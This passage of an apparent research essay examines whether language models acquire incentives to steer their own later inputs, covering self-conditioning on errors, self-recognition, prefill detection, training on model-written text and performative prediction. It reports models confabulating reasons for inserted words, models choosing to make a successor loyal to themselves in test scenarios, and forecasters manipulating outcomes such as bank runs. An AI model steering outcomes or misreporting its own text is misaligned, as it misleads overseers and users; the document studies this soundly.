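The experimenters expected suitable tokens to be hard to find in the enormous training sets of language models. Researchers could instead plant such sequences in a small model's training data and train it from scratch. They would also need a control sequence, equally rare but followed by ordinary text, because models often misjudge the probability of rare tokens for other reasons. Nobody appears to have published this test either.

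## What changes when a model reads its own output?

When a trained model generates text, its outputs become its later inputs, which teacher forcing prevented during pretraining. This doesn't create an incentive to steer, because the weights are frozen and nothing the model writes can earn a reward or change how it writes next time. But pretraining never scored the model on text that followed its own output, so its behaviour in that setting depends on how it generalises.

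A model's sampled text can contain contradictions, loops and odd phrasings that few human writers produce. The pretraining loss does little to constrain what the model predicts after them, so its predictions might get worse. The model might also detect that the text is its own and behave differently as a result.

### Do errors compound?

A simple calculation suggests that a model's output becomes almost certain to go wrong as it gets longer. Suppose a model picks a wrong token 1 percent of the time, and one wrong token makes the whole answer wrong. The chance of writing 200 tokens without an error is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 percent, so about 87 percent of 200-token answers would be wrong. Bachmann and Nagarajan attribute versions of this argument to several critics of next-token prediction, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun.

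They reply that the argument is about generation, not teacher forcing. A model that is right 99 percent of the time when it sees the true context has learned to predict well, and fails only in applying what it has learned. A program that checked the output for errors, backed up and tried another token might still get the right answer from it. Such a program could not help the models in their path puzzle, because those models never learned to predict the first step.

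The calculation doesn't depend on exposure bias either. Until the first error, everything in the context is correct, so the figure would be 87 percent even for a model that predicted equally well from its own text and from other text. Exposure bias affects what happens after the first error, when the error rate might stay at 1 percent, rise, or rise only briefly before falling back.

*Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a model writes worse when it continues its own output. The researchers trained a transformer on about 50 million words of Wikipedia and had it continue four kinds of passage: real articles, its own earlier samples, real articles with the words shuffled, and random words. It continued its own samples about as well as real articles, with no noticeable difference, which suggests that reading its own output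 did no serious harm. The model wrote fairly good text even after shuffled articles, and after random words its output still had basic grammatical structure. The researchers called this ability self-recovery.

They also divided the quality of continuations that followed real text by the quality of those that followed the model's own text, so a ratio of 1 means the model's own text did no harm. With quality measured by BLEU, which scores overlap with reference texts, the ratio stayed between 0.998 and 1.003 as the context grew from 20 to 60 words. When shuffled text replaced the model's own, the ratio was 1.06 at 20 words and 1.10 at 60. The measure could therefore detect harm from a damaged context, but it showed almost none from the model's own text.

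Tests of open-ended prose can miss errors, however, because a false sentence can still be fluent and share many phrases with real articles. One sample, continuing an article about Air Vice Marshal Frank Headlam, has him flying Mitsubishi Zero fighters just after the war. Errors are easier to detect in tasks with a single right answer.

### Mistakes in the context

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a task so simple that most made almost no mistakes on the first step. The prompt contains a dictionary of five-letter words, each assigned a number between −99 and 99. On every turn, the user names one word, and the model adds its number to a running total. The model doesn't need outside knowledge or a plan. Even so, Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

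If the error rate were the same at every step, the number of steps a model could complete with a 50 percent chance of success would be ln 0.5 / ln p, where p is the accuracy per step. That is about 69 steps at 99 percent accuracy and 693 at 99.9 percent. But accuracy per step fell as the task went on. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model changed the previous total by the right amount, so an old mistake carried forward did not count again.

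The decline might come from the longer context or from the model's earlier mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, models with more than 200 billion weights were still almost perfect. As the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy at turn 100 fell, even in these large models. The researchers call this self-conditioning and suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation will tend to continue a record full of errors with more errors.

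Qwen3 models that write out their reasoning before answering didn't show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce the right answer rather than the likely continuation. The program also removed their reasoning from earlier turns, and their new reasoning didn't refer to their earlier totals. Asking other models to reason step by step didn't remove the effect, but showing them only the most recent turns reduced it.

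Reasoning gives less protection when the task requires the model to read the faulty work. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models difficult problems with one or two wrong solutions, and told them to check each solution before writing a new one. Across eight sets of problems in mathematics, science, code and puzzles, accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 percentage points. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 13 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, with 16 attempts at each.

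| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.5 | 81.7 | 82.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8 | 55.3 | 40.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8 | 31.3 | 31.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 18.8 | 20.7 |

GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025, lost less than the equivalent of one problem, and a single wrong draft made almost no difference on the 2024 competition. The effect was much larger in the smaller open models.

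The wrong drafts also affected the structure of the new answers. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24, so each solution forms a tree, and a program can compare these trees. The models' new solutions were closer in structure to the wrong draft than solutions they wrote without one, even when the models were told that the draft was wrong. After judging the draft to be wrong themselves, the Nemotron models mostly recovered their accuracy, but GPT-OSS-20B remained much less accurate.

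Most of these drafts came from other models, so the results show that errors in the context do harm regardless of their source. Cheng and colleagues used a model's own drafts in only one test, in which GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its previous attempt. Its accuracy gradually declined, whereas a majority vote among independent attempts improved accuracy. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* describes a similar problem in ordinary conversations, where reasoning errors, false statements and quirks of style can spread from one reply to the next. In the conversations it examines, models could often answer just as well from a much shorter context, and 36.4 percent of the users' messages made sense without any of the earlier text.

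The old result and the new ones are compatible because a model can recover its fluency after a strange passage and still repeat the errors in it. He and colleagues measured recovery in the general quality of prose, while the later experiments scored whether an answer was right.

### Why drift is not steering

All these experiments show drift, meaning that a model's output changes what it does later. Steering also requires that the model produce the output because of that change. Suppose the model in the running-sum task writes 41 when the total is 43, and this makes later mistakes more likely. It has steered only if those later effects were part of the reason it wrote 41.

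One could test this by changing what an answer leads to without changing what the model knows about the current question. A model that only drifts would give 41 the same probability whatever came next. In the two-token example, a model that writes A half the time makes its next prediction easier whenever it writes A, but it isn't steering, because the corpus supports that probability.

The way tokens are picked can sometimes make generated text repetitive, which can look like the model steering towards predictable text. The program that picks the tokens has a setting called temperature. At 1, it samples from the model's probabilities unchanged, and at lower values it favours the likeliest tokens. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured the entropy, or uncertainty, of the Llama 3.1 70B base model's predictions as it wrote. Entropy fell steadily at low temperatures but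 stayed roughly flat at 1. A model that strongly favoured predictable continuations should have drifted towards them at 1 too, but with only 20 continuations per temperature, the experiment could have missed a small tendency.

### Taking one's own words as evidence

A model that reads its own output can also make a mistake unrelated to unfamiliar text. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) introduces this mistake with an imaginary fast-food assistant. When asked what is on the menu, the assistant says cheeseburgers. The customer replies that the restaurant serves tacos, and the assistant agrees. When asked again, it says cheeseburgers.

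In the conversations that such a model learns from, the person answering usually knows the menu, so the model learns to treat the answer as good evidence of what the restaurant serves. An answer that the model samples without knowing the menu provides no such evidence. But the words in the context are the same, so the model continues as if someone who knew the menu had written them. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion.

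The remedy is to treat the model's own words as interventions. In the theory of causation, an intervention sets the value of something from outside and so breaks its link with its usual causes. Let θ be the menu, a what the model said and o what the customer said next. The two ways of updating are

own words as evidence: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

own words as an intervention: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

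The sign ∝ means the results must still be scaled to add up to 1, and do(a) marks a as an intervention. The only difference is the factor P(a | θ), which is how probable the answer would be if θ were the menu. This factor belongs in the calculation if the answer came from someone who could see the menu.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the restaurant serves either burgers or tacos, with equal probability, and that staff in the training data name the right dish 90 percent of the time. The model doesn't know the menu and happens to say "burgers". The customer then mentions seeing tacos on another table. The probability of this remark is 0.8 if the restaurant serves tacos and 0.2 if it serves burgers.

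If the model treats its own answer as evidence, the weight for burgers is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.09 and the weight for tacos is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.04, so the probability of burgers is 0.09 / 0.13, or 69 percent. If it treats the answer as an intervention, the weights are 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the probability of burgers is 0.1 / 0.5, or 20 percent. The last row of the table assumes that the model then outputs "burgers" again and treats this as a second, independent piece of evidence.

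| Stage | Probability of burgers, own words as evidence | Probability of burgers, own words as intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone speaks | 50% | 50% |
| The model says "burgers" | 90% | 50% |
| The customer mentions tacos | 69% | 20% |
| The model says "burgers" again | 95% | 20% |

In the left-hand column, the model's first guess outweighs the customer's remark, and repeating the guess makes the model even more confident. In the right-hand column, only the customer's remark changes the probability.

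Ortega and colleagues simulated a similar problem with five slot machines. The best machine paid out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. An expert who knew which was best chose it 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. A program that was given these figures, but not which machine was best, imitated the expert for 20 rounds. When the program treated its own choices as evidence of which machine was best, two of three runs settled on a wrong machine. In one of them, it played the same bad machine 19 times out of 20, although it won only five times. When the program treated its choices as interventions, all three runs ended up mostly on the best machine.

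How much this matters for a language model depends on what else is in the context. If the prompt includes the menu, θ is already known and the two calculations agree. They differ most when the hidden fact matters and the user reveals little about it. Self-conditioning could partly have the same cause. In human writing, a page of wrong sums suggests a careless writer, who will probably get the next one wrong too. Sinha and colleagues similarly describe the model as drifting towards a personality that makes errors.

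A fixed corpus can't easily teach a model to make the distinction. Ortega and colleagues propose letting the model act and then asking an expert what they would have done in its place. The loss scores the probability the model gave to the expert's action, and a stop-gradient keeps training from adjusting the model through the action it sampled. But the expert has to be available during training. A recorded conversation contains no replies to the model's guesses, so once a guess differs from the record, the rest of the record no longer fits. Scheduled sampling has this problem because it keeps the old text as the target.

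A model that treats its own words as interventions can still consider their consequences. Treating an answer as an intervention cuts the link from the menu to the answer, but leaves the link from the answer to what the customer does next. The model could understand that its answer of "burgers" is no evidence about the menu, and also that the customer will now expect a burger. LCDT instead cuts the links from an agent's decision to other agents' decisions.

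### Can a model tell that it is reading its own text?

A model has to distinguish its own words from a user's to treat them differently. janus claimed in 2023 that larger models often become aware that they are generating text rather than predicting existing text. A model could tell the two apart because generated text drifts away from the training distribution.

One commenter doubted that a model would write that it was a language model unless a prompt pushed it to. Another had seen a larger model do so, but wasn't allowed to share the outputs. Sceptical commenters asked for a reproducible demonstration in base models. One of them argued that training would penalise any such statement unless the corpus contained similar ones. This argument is strong for contexts that resemble the corpus, but the claim was about text that has drifted away from it, where training doesn't directly penalise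 anything.

The best comparison of base and fine-tuned models so far is by G. and Lindsey, who measured how confidently models predict the next token while reading different texts. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and four other fine-tuned models answered the same 20 prompts, and Llama then read all the answers. Its predictions had lower entropy on its own answers than on the others'. The other four models, given the same test, also had their lowest entropy on their own answers. The base version of Llama showed almost no difference.

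That base model was reading answers by its fine-tuned version, however, so the texts weren't strictly its own. A second experiment avoids this problem by testing OLMo-3, an open model with 32 billion weights, at successive stages of training. Each version read its own output and text by other models. The base version's entropy was essentially the same on both. After instruction tuning, the model had lower entropy on its own text, but only where the format marked it as the assistant's reply. Preference alignment extended the effect to text without that marking, and reinforcement learning made the effect larger. Among fine-tuned models, those with about 2 billion weights showed no effect, while those with about 70 billion had entropy 0.1 to 0.4 nats lower on their own text (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

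A model can have lower entropy on its own answers without recognising that it wrote them. Those answers consist mostly of words to which it assigns high probability, and both base and fine-tuned models tend to make more confident predictions after a likely word. Fine-tuning may strengthen this tendency until it looks like recognition. G. and Lindsey mention such a feedback effect as a possible explanation. Their experiments also don't settle janus's claim, because they didn't test whether a base model writing at length begins to treat its text as machine-written. But the experiments are reproducible, and they found no sign of self-recognition in base models.

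Asking a model directly whether it wrote a text gives mixed results. According to *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025), earlier work by Ackerman and colleagues found that the fine-tuned Llama-3-8B could recognise its own writing in various tasks, while the base model did poorly. *Know Thyself?* (2025) reports that ten models failed a harder test. They identified which of the ten had written a text about as often as chance would predict. Most scored below 90 percent when asked only whether they had written it themselves. A model that always answered no would score 90 percent if each of the ten wrote an equal share of the texts.

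Models that identify their own text may be recognising a type of writer. G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, showed Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct one-sentence summaries of news articles and asked whether it had written them. The model gave a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 for its own summaries and almost zero for human ones, but it was about as confident that it had written a base model's summaries. When the same Llama model wrote in the style of a librarian, it later gave a probability of 0.89 that the text was its own. When it wrote as a pirate, the probability was 0.05. Its answers seem to depend on whether its usual assistant character could have written the text. This is a useful clue to authorship, but it fails when another system writes in the same style or the model plays a different character.

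### Detecting inserted words

If a model represents what it was about to write, it can also use that to detect text it didn't write. G. and Lindsey asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to think of a food, but started its answer for it with "Haggis is". They then asked it whether someone else had written that opening. In the five subject areas they focused on, where short insertions reliably triggered detection, the model gave a probability between 0.56 and 0.99 that someone else had.

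Next, the researchers replaced the model's stored intermediate results for the user's request with those from a request specifically about haggis. The inserted words now matched what the model had apparently intended to say, and the probability fell below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth. The model therefore seems to compare its answer with a stored intention. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that models check their output against their earlier intentions.

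Stronger models can detect some insertions, but not reliably. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models about harmless preferences, such as whether they preferred indie or blockbuster games, and kept the questions that a model answered the same way in seven wordings. They then inserted arguments for the other option, let the model continue, and asked it whether any of its earlier text had come from elsewhere. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, detected between 9 and 35 percent of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never reported an insertion when there was none. With stronger prompting, it detected 95 percent of those placed in its reasoning.

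Models also often returned to their original preference without reporting that anything was wrong. Across models and types of insertion, noticing and returning were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.08). An unfamiliar style mostly affected whether a model noticed the insertion, while an unfamiliar opinion mostly affected whether it returned to its original preference. Some apparent detection was due to hidden formatting tags that the testing software had left in the inserted messages in one set of transcripts. Removing the tags substantially changed how often models disowned the text. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned almost everything in a set of coding transcripts, including most of its own successful work.

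Models rarely mention that their output has been tampered with when nobody asks. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) replaced every "the" with an unrelated word such as "scarf" while 19 fine-tuned models were answering simple questions. Each model was tested on 10,100 combinations of question and replacement word. For every model, the tokens after a replacement were more surprising than those in an undisturbed answer, by 0.06 to 0.54 nats on average. The models remarked that a word was out of place in 1 to 46 percent of replies, depending on the model. They said that a word had replaced another in fewer than 0.1 percent. Some models blamed a typo or the user, and one said it had been trying to be playful.

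An odd word makes any text harder to continue, so the rise in surprise doesn't show that the models knew the words weren't theirs. Their explanations are more informative. A model that says it inserted "scarf" as a joke is treating the word as its own and inventing a reason for it, much as the fast-food assistant treats its guess as knowledge of the menu.

### What recognition would do to consequence-blindness

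A model can recognise its own text and still be consequence-blind, because consequence-blindness depends on how it chooses the next word. It could know that it wrote the last paragraph and will read the next one, and still give every word the probability that the evidence supports. Recognition by itself also doesn't add a reward for steering.

Self-recognition would, however, remove one obstacle to steering. Pretraining discourages a model from steering everywhere, but a model that steered only when reading its own output, like the last kind on Hudson's list, could still predict the corpus perfectly. To do so, it would need some way to distinguish its own output from the corpus. It is therefore mildly reassuring that the base models G. and Lindsey tested showed no self-recognition. This is less reassuring for fine-tuned models, which can sometimes recognise their own text.

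G. and Lindsey suggest that a model that knows it is acting might benefit from making its choices less random, because random sampling can disrupt its plans. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct does write very predictably, with a median entropy per token of 0.02 nats on its own chat answers, compared with 1.74 on ordinary web text. This would be steering if the model narrowed its choices in order to control the text it would have to continue. But fine-tuning on a narrow range of answers would also make its writing predictable, and the experiments don't distinguish the two explanations.

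The rare-symbol test described earlier could help separate them. Researchers would measure the symbol's probability after a passage from the corpus and again after a passage the model had written. A model that steered only in its own text would give the symbol a higher probability after its own passage. They would still need the control sequence, because an unfamiliar context may distort the prediction of any rare token.

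## Does training on model-written text bring the incentive back?

Training on model-written text rewards a model for steering only if the model's predictions change what it later has to predict and the training method gives it credit for that change. Neither condition holds when the text is part of a fixed corpus, which is how most model-written text reaches a new model. The text can still do harm, because the new model learns to imitate the model that wrote it.

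### Old model text in a new corpus

Suppose a developer collects a training corpus from the web, and earlier models wrote a quarter of it. The corpus is fixed by the time training starts, so the new model's predictions can't change what the earlier models wrote. The assumptions behind consequence-blindness therefore hold within a single training run, though janus warns that they partly fail on model-written text.

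A new model trained on older models' text learns their habits. In the earlier two-token corpus, half the texts began with A, but a model rewarded for steering began 81 percent of its texts with A because that made the next token easier to predict. If half of a new corpus came from people and half from that model, 65.5 percent of the texts would begin with A. A new model trained on this corpus with teacher forcing would learn to begin texts with A at that rate. It would inherit some of the steering as a habit, but nothing would push it above 65.5 percent.

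Any new corpus from the web will contain a lot of model-written text unless developers remove it. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled more than 5 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive widely used for training. They estimate that about 24 percent of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

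*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, found a much lower share, 10 percent of English-language pages in July 2026. Part of the gap probably comes from method, since the Pew study counted the pages that one detector flagged, while Visokay and colleagues adjusted for the detectors' mistakes. Language doesn't explain the gap, because Visokay and colleagues found AI text to be more common in English. Old pages also keep the overall share down. The Pew study found signs of AI writing in more than a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports an estimate by the marketing firm Graphite that puts the share among new articles at about half since early 2025.

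The share of AI text in a training corpus could be quite different from its share on the web, because it depends on which pages developers keep. Graphite found that AI-written articles largely don't appear in Google or ChatGPT. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 11.6 percent of pages from the most widely linked sites and 27.5 percent from the least linked, so a developer who favours well-linked sources would take in less of it.

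### What the corpus says about AI

The content of model-written text may matter more than its quantity. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models behave like the AIs described in their training text. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each, changing only the text about AI. One model had an ordinary corpus, and another had a corpus with most discussion of AI removed. Two more had the ordinary corpus plus about 1 percent of extra documents describing AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AIs behaved well in one model's extra documents but not in the other's. Other language models, including GPT-5 Mini, wrote these documents, so the experiment is a case of training on model-written text.

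The researchers then gave each base model 4,174 short scenarios and asked what an AI assistant would do. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to its own. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option.

| Corpus | Scenarios covered by the extra documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
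| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The drop from 45 to 9 percent could partly reflect rehearsal, because each of those scenarios had about 2,800 documents showing an AI making the right choice. The drop from 40 to 6 percent is better evidence, since the researchers wrote no documents for those scenarios. But all the questions had the same two-option format, and choosing the right option doesn't show how a model would behave over a long task.

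The benefit persisted after fine-tuning. All the models went through the same instruction tuning and preference alignment, and were then prompted to act as a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. The model that had been trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned option 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on the ordinary corpus.

Tice and colleagues call the harmful version of this effect self-fulfilling misalignment. People write that AI will misbehave, their text enters the corpus, and a model trained on it misbehaves when asked to act as an AI assistant. *Alignment Pretraining Shows Promise*, a forum post that traces the idea's history, lists a 2025 article in which the blogger Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, explained why they weren't worried about it. Some of the experiment's results support them. Adding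 documents about misbehaving AI raised the misaligned share by only six points on the scenarios they covered and not at all on the others. After fine-tuning, that model did better than the one trained on the ordinary corpus. But removing ordinary discussion of AI helped considerably.

None of this is steering, because the models were imitating what they had read about AI and no training update depended on the effects of their answers.

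### The model's own samples as context

A developer can also put the model's own text into its contexts during training. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio et al., 2015) proposed this as a remedy for exposure bias. At each position, the program randomly adds either the true token or one sampled from the model to the context. At first it always uses the true token, and it uses samples more often as training goes on. The objective is otherwise the same as in teacher forcing, as *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (2019) points out, so the target is still the true next token.

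The method raised the BLEU-4 score of image captions from 28.8 to 30.6 and helped the team win a captioning contest in 2015. Using the model's own tokens every time lowered the score to 11.2.

Huszár proved that scheduled sampling nevertheless trains models toward the wrong distribution. A sampled first token carries no information about the target second token, so the best prediction after it is the overall frequency of each second token. If training mixes true and sampled first tokens, the best prediction lies between these frequencies and the correct probabilities.

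In the two-token corpus, for example, the same token always follows A, and it ends half of all texts. Suppose the program uses a sampled first token half the time. The token that follows A in the corpus is certain to come next when the A is from the corpus, but comes next only half the time when the model sampled the A. The best prediction therefore gives that token a probability of 0.75, and a model that learned this would, a quarter of the time, follow A with a token that never follows it in the corpus. Huszár suspects that the method did well in practice because training stopped before reaching this optimum.

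The error gives the model no reason to steer, because the token it samples doesn't change the target. Some samples might still lead to a lower loss at the next position, but Bengio and colleagues didn't pass the gradient back through the sampled token, so training didn't reinforce those choices.

### Retraining round after round

Developers train new models regularly, and the outputs of one model can end up in the data for the next. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, calculates where this leads. Let P* be the distribution of fresh text from people, P_t the model after t rounds, and λ the share of each new dataset that the latest model wrote. If each model fits its data perfectly, then

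P_t₊₁ = (1 − λ)P* + λP_t

P_t − P* = λᵗ (P₀ − P*)

Each round multiplies the model's distance from human text by λ. If λ is 0.24, about 6 percent of the original distance is left after two rounds. If λ is 0.9, it takes seven rounds to halve the distance. The distance shrinks more slowly if developers keep all the old data and add to it. If each addition is half human and half model-written, the distance is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, so a tenfold reduction takes about 100 times as many rounds.

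The calculation assumes unlimited data. In practice, a kind of sentence that a model writes once in a million samples has a 37 percent chance of not appearing in the next million. A model trained only on those samples might never produce it. This loss of variety over many rounds of training is called model collapse. Earlier work that Hardt cites found that fresh or accumulated human text can prevent it.

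If λ is 1, every distribution reproduces itself, apart from sampling noise. This helps explain why janus finds it unclear what a model that predicts itself should output. The formula also applies separately to each context, and some contexts are followed by almost no human writing. Where the context shows that an AI assistant is about to reply, for example, an AI assistant probably wrote most of the replies in the corpus. Expectations about how AI behaves could therefore persist in those contexts for many rounds, even if people wrote most of the corpus. Human text elsewhere would still have some influence, because a real model uses the same weights in every context.

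When a model is retrained repeatedly, steering can lower its loss even though no update rewards steering. Suppose a company updates its chatbot every night by training it to predict the day's conversations, including what users wrote. The chatbot's average loss would fall if its replies led users to send more predictable messages. But each update treats the day's text as fixed, so it doesn't reinforce replies for making those messages predictable. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the incentive is present but hidden, and it would be revealed if the company also ran many versions and kept the one with the lowest loss.

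### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can also change the outcome that scores it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that predicts which borrowers will default. It charges them more interest, which makes them more likely to default. If D(θ) is the data that result from using a model with weights θ, there are two ways to define the best model:

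a performatively optimal θ minimises E_{z∼D(θ)}[ ℓ(z; θ) ]

a performatively stable θ_S minimises E_{z∼D(θ_S)}[ ℓ(z; θ) ] over θ

The optimal model has the lowest loss once its effect on the data is counted. A stable model has the lowest loss on the data its own use produces, with those data held fixed. If a developer repeatedly retrains a model on the data its last version produced, the process can settle only at a stable model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it will settle if the loss is smooth and curves strongly enough and the data don't respond too strongly to the model.

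Suppose a model publishes a daily forecast p that a town's petrol stations will run dry. More drivers fill up when the forecast is higher, so the true probability is q = 0.2 + 0.6p. Retraining on the results sets each new forecast to the last true probability. Starting at 0.20, the forecasts rise to 0.32, 0.39 and 0.44 and approach 0.50. At 0.50 the forecast equals the true probability, and the average log loss is 1 bit, the same as for a fair coin.

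A forecaster that takes its own effect into account can do better.

| Forecast | True probability | Loss of an accurate forecast | Added loss from the error | Total loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 0.835 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.27 | 1.05 |

The lowest loss comes from a forecast of about 0.835. The true probability of a shortage under that forecast is only 0.70, and the error adds 0.08 bits of loss. But the forecast also makes shortages easier to predict, which lowers the loss by 0.12 bits. A forecast of 0.165 gives the same loss by making shortages rarer. Such a forecaster would have an incentive to make the outcome predictable, but no incentive to favor a shortage over no shortage.

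The derivative of the loss shows which kinds of training reward this. In natural units, it is

(p − q) / (p(1 − p)) − 0.6 ln(p / (1 − p))

The term before the minus sign in the middle treats q as fixed and is zero when the forecast is accurate. The term with the logarithm comes from the forecast's effect on q, and it rewards steering by pushing forecasts away from 0.50. It is zero at 0.50, but the balance there is unstable because the loss is higher than at any nearby forecast.

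Ordinary gradient training follows only the part of the gradient that treats q as fixed, even when the model learns from outcomes that its own forecasts have influenced. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues show in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) that such training behaves, on average, as if a stop-gradient were applied to the outcome. Policy gradients, a method from reinforcement learning, would include both parts.

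Retraining can do harm even when nothing rewards the model for steering. A forecast of zero would leave the town with a 20 percent chance of a shortage, but retraining settles on a forecast that makes the chance 50 percent. In another example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI forecasts the chance of a run on a bank, and depositors react to the forecast. Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent would each be accurate once depositors had reacted. If the newspaper keeps retraining the AI on the true probability, forecasts that start just below 60 percent fall to 10 percent, and forecasts that start just above it rise to 90 percent. The 90 percent forecast would be accurate, but the AI's own forecasts would have made the run that likely.

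### Can a better scoring rule make honesty pay?

The log loss is a strictly proper scoring rule, so an honest forecast has a better expected score than any other. This holds only if the forecast can't affect the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy stated this condition in 1956. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022), Chan showed that these rules can reward manipulation when a forecast does affect the outcome, and constructed rules that avoid the problem in a simple model with two outcomes.

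Oesterheld and colleagues studied the limits of such a repair. They count a forecast as honest if it is a fixed point, meaning that it still matches the forecaster's beliefs after it is published. They prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases where exactly one forecast is honest but another scores better. With feedback drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest.

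The problem is more common than the petrol example suggests. When the honest forecast is 0.50, as it is there, steering lowers the loss only if the feedback is stronger than 0.5. For any other honest forecast strictly between 0 and 1, even weak feedback of this kind shifts the forecast with the lowest log loss away from the honest one. If the true probability were 0.56 + 0.2p, where p is the forecast, the honest forecast would be 0.70, but a forecast of about 0.75 would have the lowest loss and would make the true probability 0.71.

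When there are only two outcomes and the forecast's influence has a known limit, a suitable scoring rule can make the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as desired. But such rules make accuracy matter far more at some probabilities than at others. For the feedback in the petrol example, the rule that Oesterheld and colleagues use would keep the error below one percentage point, but accuracy near 2/3 would matter about 1,200 times as much as accuracy near 1/2. An AI trained with this rule might predict poorly near 1/2.

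No proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small when there are three or more outcomes, and a language model chooses among many thousands of tokens. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the best report under a standard quadratic score differed from the true probabilities by an average straight-line distance of 0.10.

These theorems describe which forecast scores best, but ordinary gradient training doesn't search for that forecast. The theorems matter more for training methods that do search for it, and for a model that has learned to choose its predictions by their expected score, which is one of the possibilities Hudson lists.

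### Filtering, labelling and fresh text

A fixed corpus provides no reward for steering, so filtering out model-written text can't remove one. Filtering can reduce imitation of earlier models and the risk of model collapse, but it is hard to do well. One detector that Visokay and colleagues tested caught only 15 percent of the AI-written text in languages other than English. Filtering also misses human writing that a model influenced, such as a reporter's article about a petrol shortage that a model's forecast helped cause.

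Another remedy is to remove text about AI, whether a person or a model wrote it. Tice and colleagues used word lists to flag such text, which came to about 9 percent of the pretraining data. Removing it helped much less than adding documents about well-behaved AI. Adding those documents only in the last tenth of base-model training gave most of the benefit, and average performance on capability tests fell by at most four percentage points. Adding good examples is therefore the more promising remedy, although janus cautions that a model might notice that it differs from the AIs in its training data and act differently.

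Labelling keeps model-written text in the corpus but marks it as model-written. A new model could then learn how AI systems write without taking their text for human writing, much as LawZero wants its Predictor to distinguish claims from facts. Developers could label their own models' outputs using their records, without relying on a detector. But λ is 1 after such a label, so Hardt's formula suggests that in those contexts each model would learn only from earlier models. If a deployed assistant also writes after that label, human text would do little to correct it. Developers would therefore need to combine labelling with carefully chosen examples of how an AI should behave.

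Neither remedy helps when a forecast changes the outcome it predicts. Developers can avoid rewarding steering if they score only forecasts that nobody saw, as with the counterfactual oracle, and don't use the accuracy of published forecasts to choose between versions of a model. Context swapping is less reliable, since it failed in the more realistic simulation. If developers instead keep retraining on live outcomes with ordinary gradient updates, they need to check how the forecasts affect those outcomes, because a forecast of a bank run will look accurate even if it caused the run.

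## Which kinds of fine-tuning keep the property, and which end it?

Fine-tuning rewards steering when the update to an early token depends on how the model's own later text turned out. This happens in reinforcement learning on whole answers but not in supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers. Some methods that look like supervised fine-tuning have the same effect as reinforcement learning.

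| Method | Who writes the text | What the update to an early token depends on | Rewards steering? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on human answers | People | That token | No |
| Fine-tuning on another model's answers | Another model | That token | No |
| Distillation on the model's own text, with the text treated as fixed | The model | A teacher's probabilities for that token | No |
| The same, with the full gradient | The model | The teacher's probabilities for that token and all later ones | Yes |
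| Fine-tuning on the model's own filtered answers | The model | Whether the whole answer passed the filter | Yes |
| Preference optimisation | Usually the model | Which whole answer won | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | The model | The score of the whole answer or task | Yes |

### Answers that someone else wrote

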